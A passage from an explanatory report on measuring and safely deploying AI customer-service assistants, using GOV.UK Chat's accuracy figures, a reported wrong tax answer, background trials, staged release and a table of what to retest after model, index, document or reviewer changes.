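| Attempts to trick it into a harmful answer | 508, all unsuccessful |

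Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. Many inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the 88% of in-scope questions that the assistant answered, about 79% of all in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

Only 45 app users answered the survey, so the true usefulness figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. The 508 failed attacks suggest a success rate below about 0.6%, by the same arithmetic as for the 149 seeded cases. But that assumes the attempts were independent, and one determined user may have made many of them. It also assumes that GDS would have noticed a successful attack.

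GDS then made the assistant available in its app on 26 March 2026 without announcing it. By the official launch in May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). But if 10% of answers were inaccurate in some way, 15,000 questions could have produced up to 1,500 inaccurate answers. After the launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked about selling two MacBooks for £1,300. LBC reported that the assistant told him the answer would depend on whether capital gains tax applied to the profit, although capital gains tax doesn't apply to a MacBook.

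GDS's published figures describe the quality of the answers. They don't include the share of flawed answers that its automatic checks stop or its staff later find, so nobody can use them to calculate an overall catch rate.

### Running without effect on customers

The quiet release in March still gave answers to real people. A shop can first run its assistant in the background while staff continue to answer customers. The assistant drafts a reply to each question, and the shop checks whether the rule would have escalated it, but neither the draft nor the check affects the customer. Mazzoni and Failla's first stage, in which people never see the system's drafts, works the same way.

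After two weeks, experts can compare the drafts with the staff's replies. They should judge every disagreement, because staff make mistakes too, and a sample of the agreements, because the draft and the reply could both rely on the same outdated page. Reviewers can then assess the flagged drafts as if they were live, which gives the shop its first measure of how well the rules and reviewers work together.

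A background trial can't show how customers would answer the assistant's questions, such as where they bought the camera. Reviewers may also take less care when they know that the customer already has a reply. After the trial, the shop should therefore release the assistant to a small share of customers first, perhaps 5%, and compare the catch rate with the trial's.

### Retesting after a change

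GDS requires each change to GOV.UK Chat to improve at least one of six qualities without harming the others. The six qualities include accuracy, completeness, and whether the answer stays within the retrieved guidance. A shop needs a similar rule because even a seemingly unrelated update can change which answers reach a reviewer.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
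| New language model or instructions | The model answers when it should abstain, or omits conditions | All five versions of each case, and the automatic checker |
| New search index or embedding model | The right page falls in the ranking, or similarity scores no longer mean the same | Searches with known results, and every trigger based on a score |
| New or edited documents | An old copy remains, or a new page conflicts with another | Questions that use those pages, and the correct answers in the test set |
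| New reviewers or review screen | Reviewers overlook faults that they used to catch | Seeded cases for reviewers |

Comparing total scores isn't enough, because they can hide new failures. Suppose the old model handles 360 of 400 cases correctly and the new one handles 364. The new model may have fixed 16 failures and introduced 12 new ones, and a net gain of four could easily be chance. If five of the 12 new failures involve lapsed pages, the shop should keep the old model until it finds out why.

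The expected answers also need dates. If the shop extends its return period to 21 days in February, "no" becomes the wrong answer for a camera bought under the new policy 17 days ago. A test set that still expects "no" would fail a correct system, and staff might bring back the old limit to make it pass.
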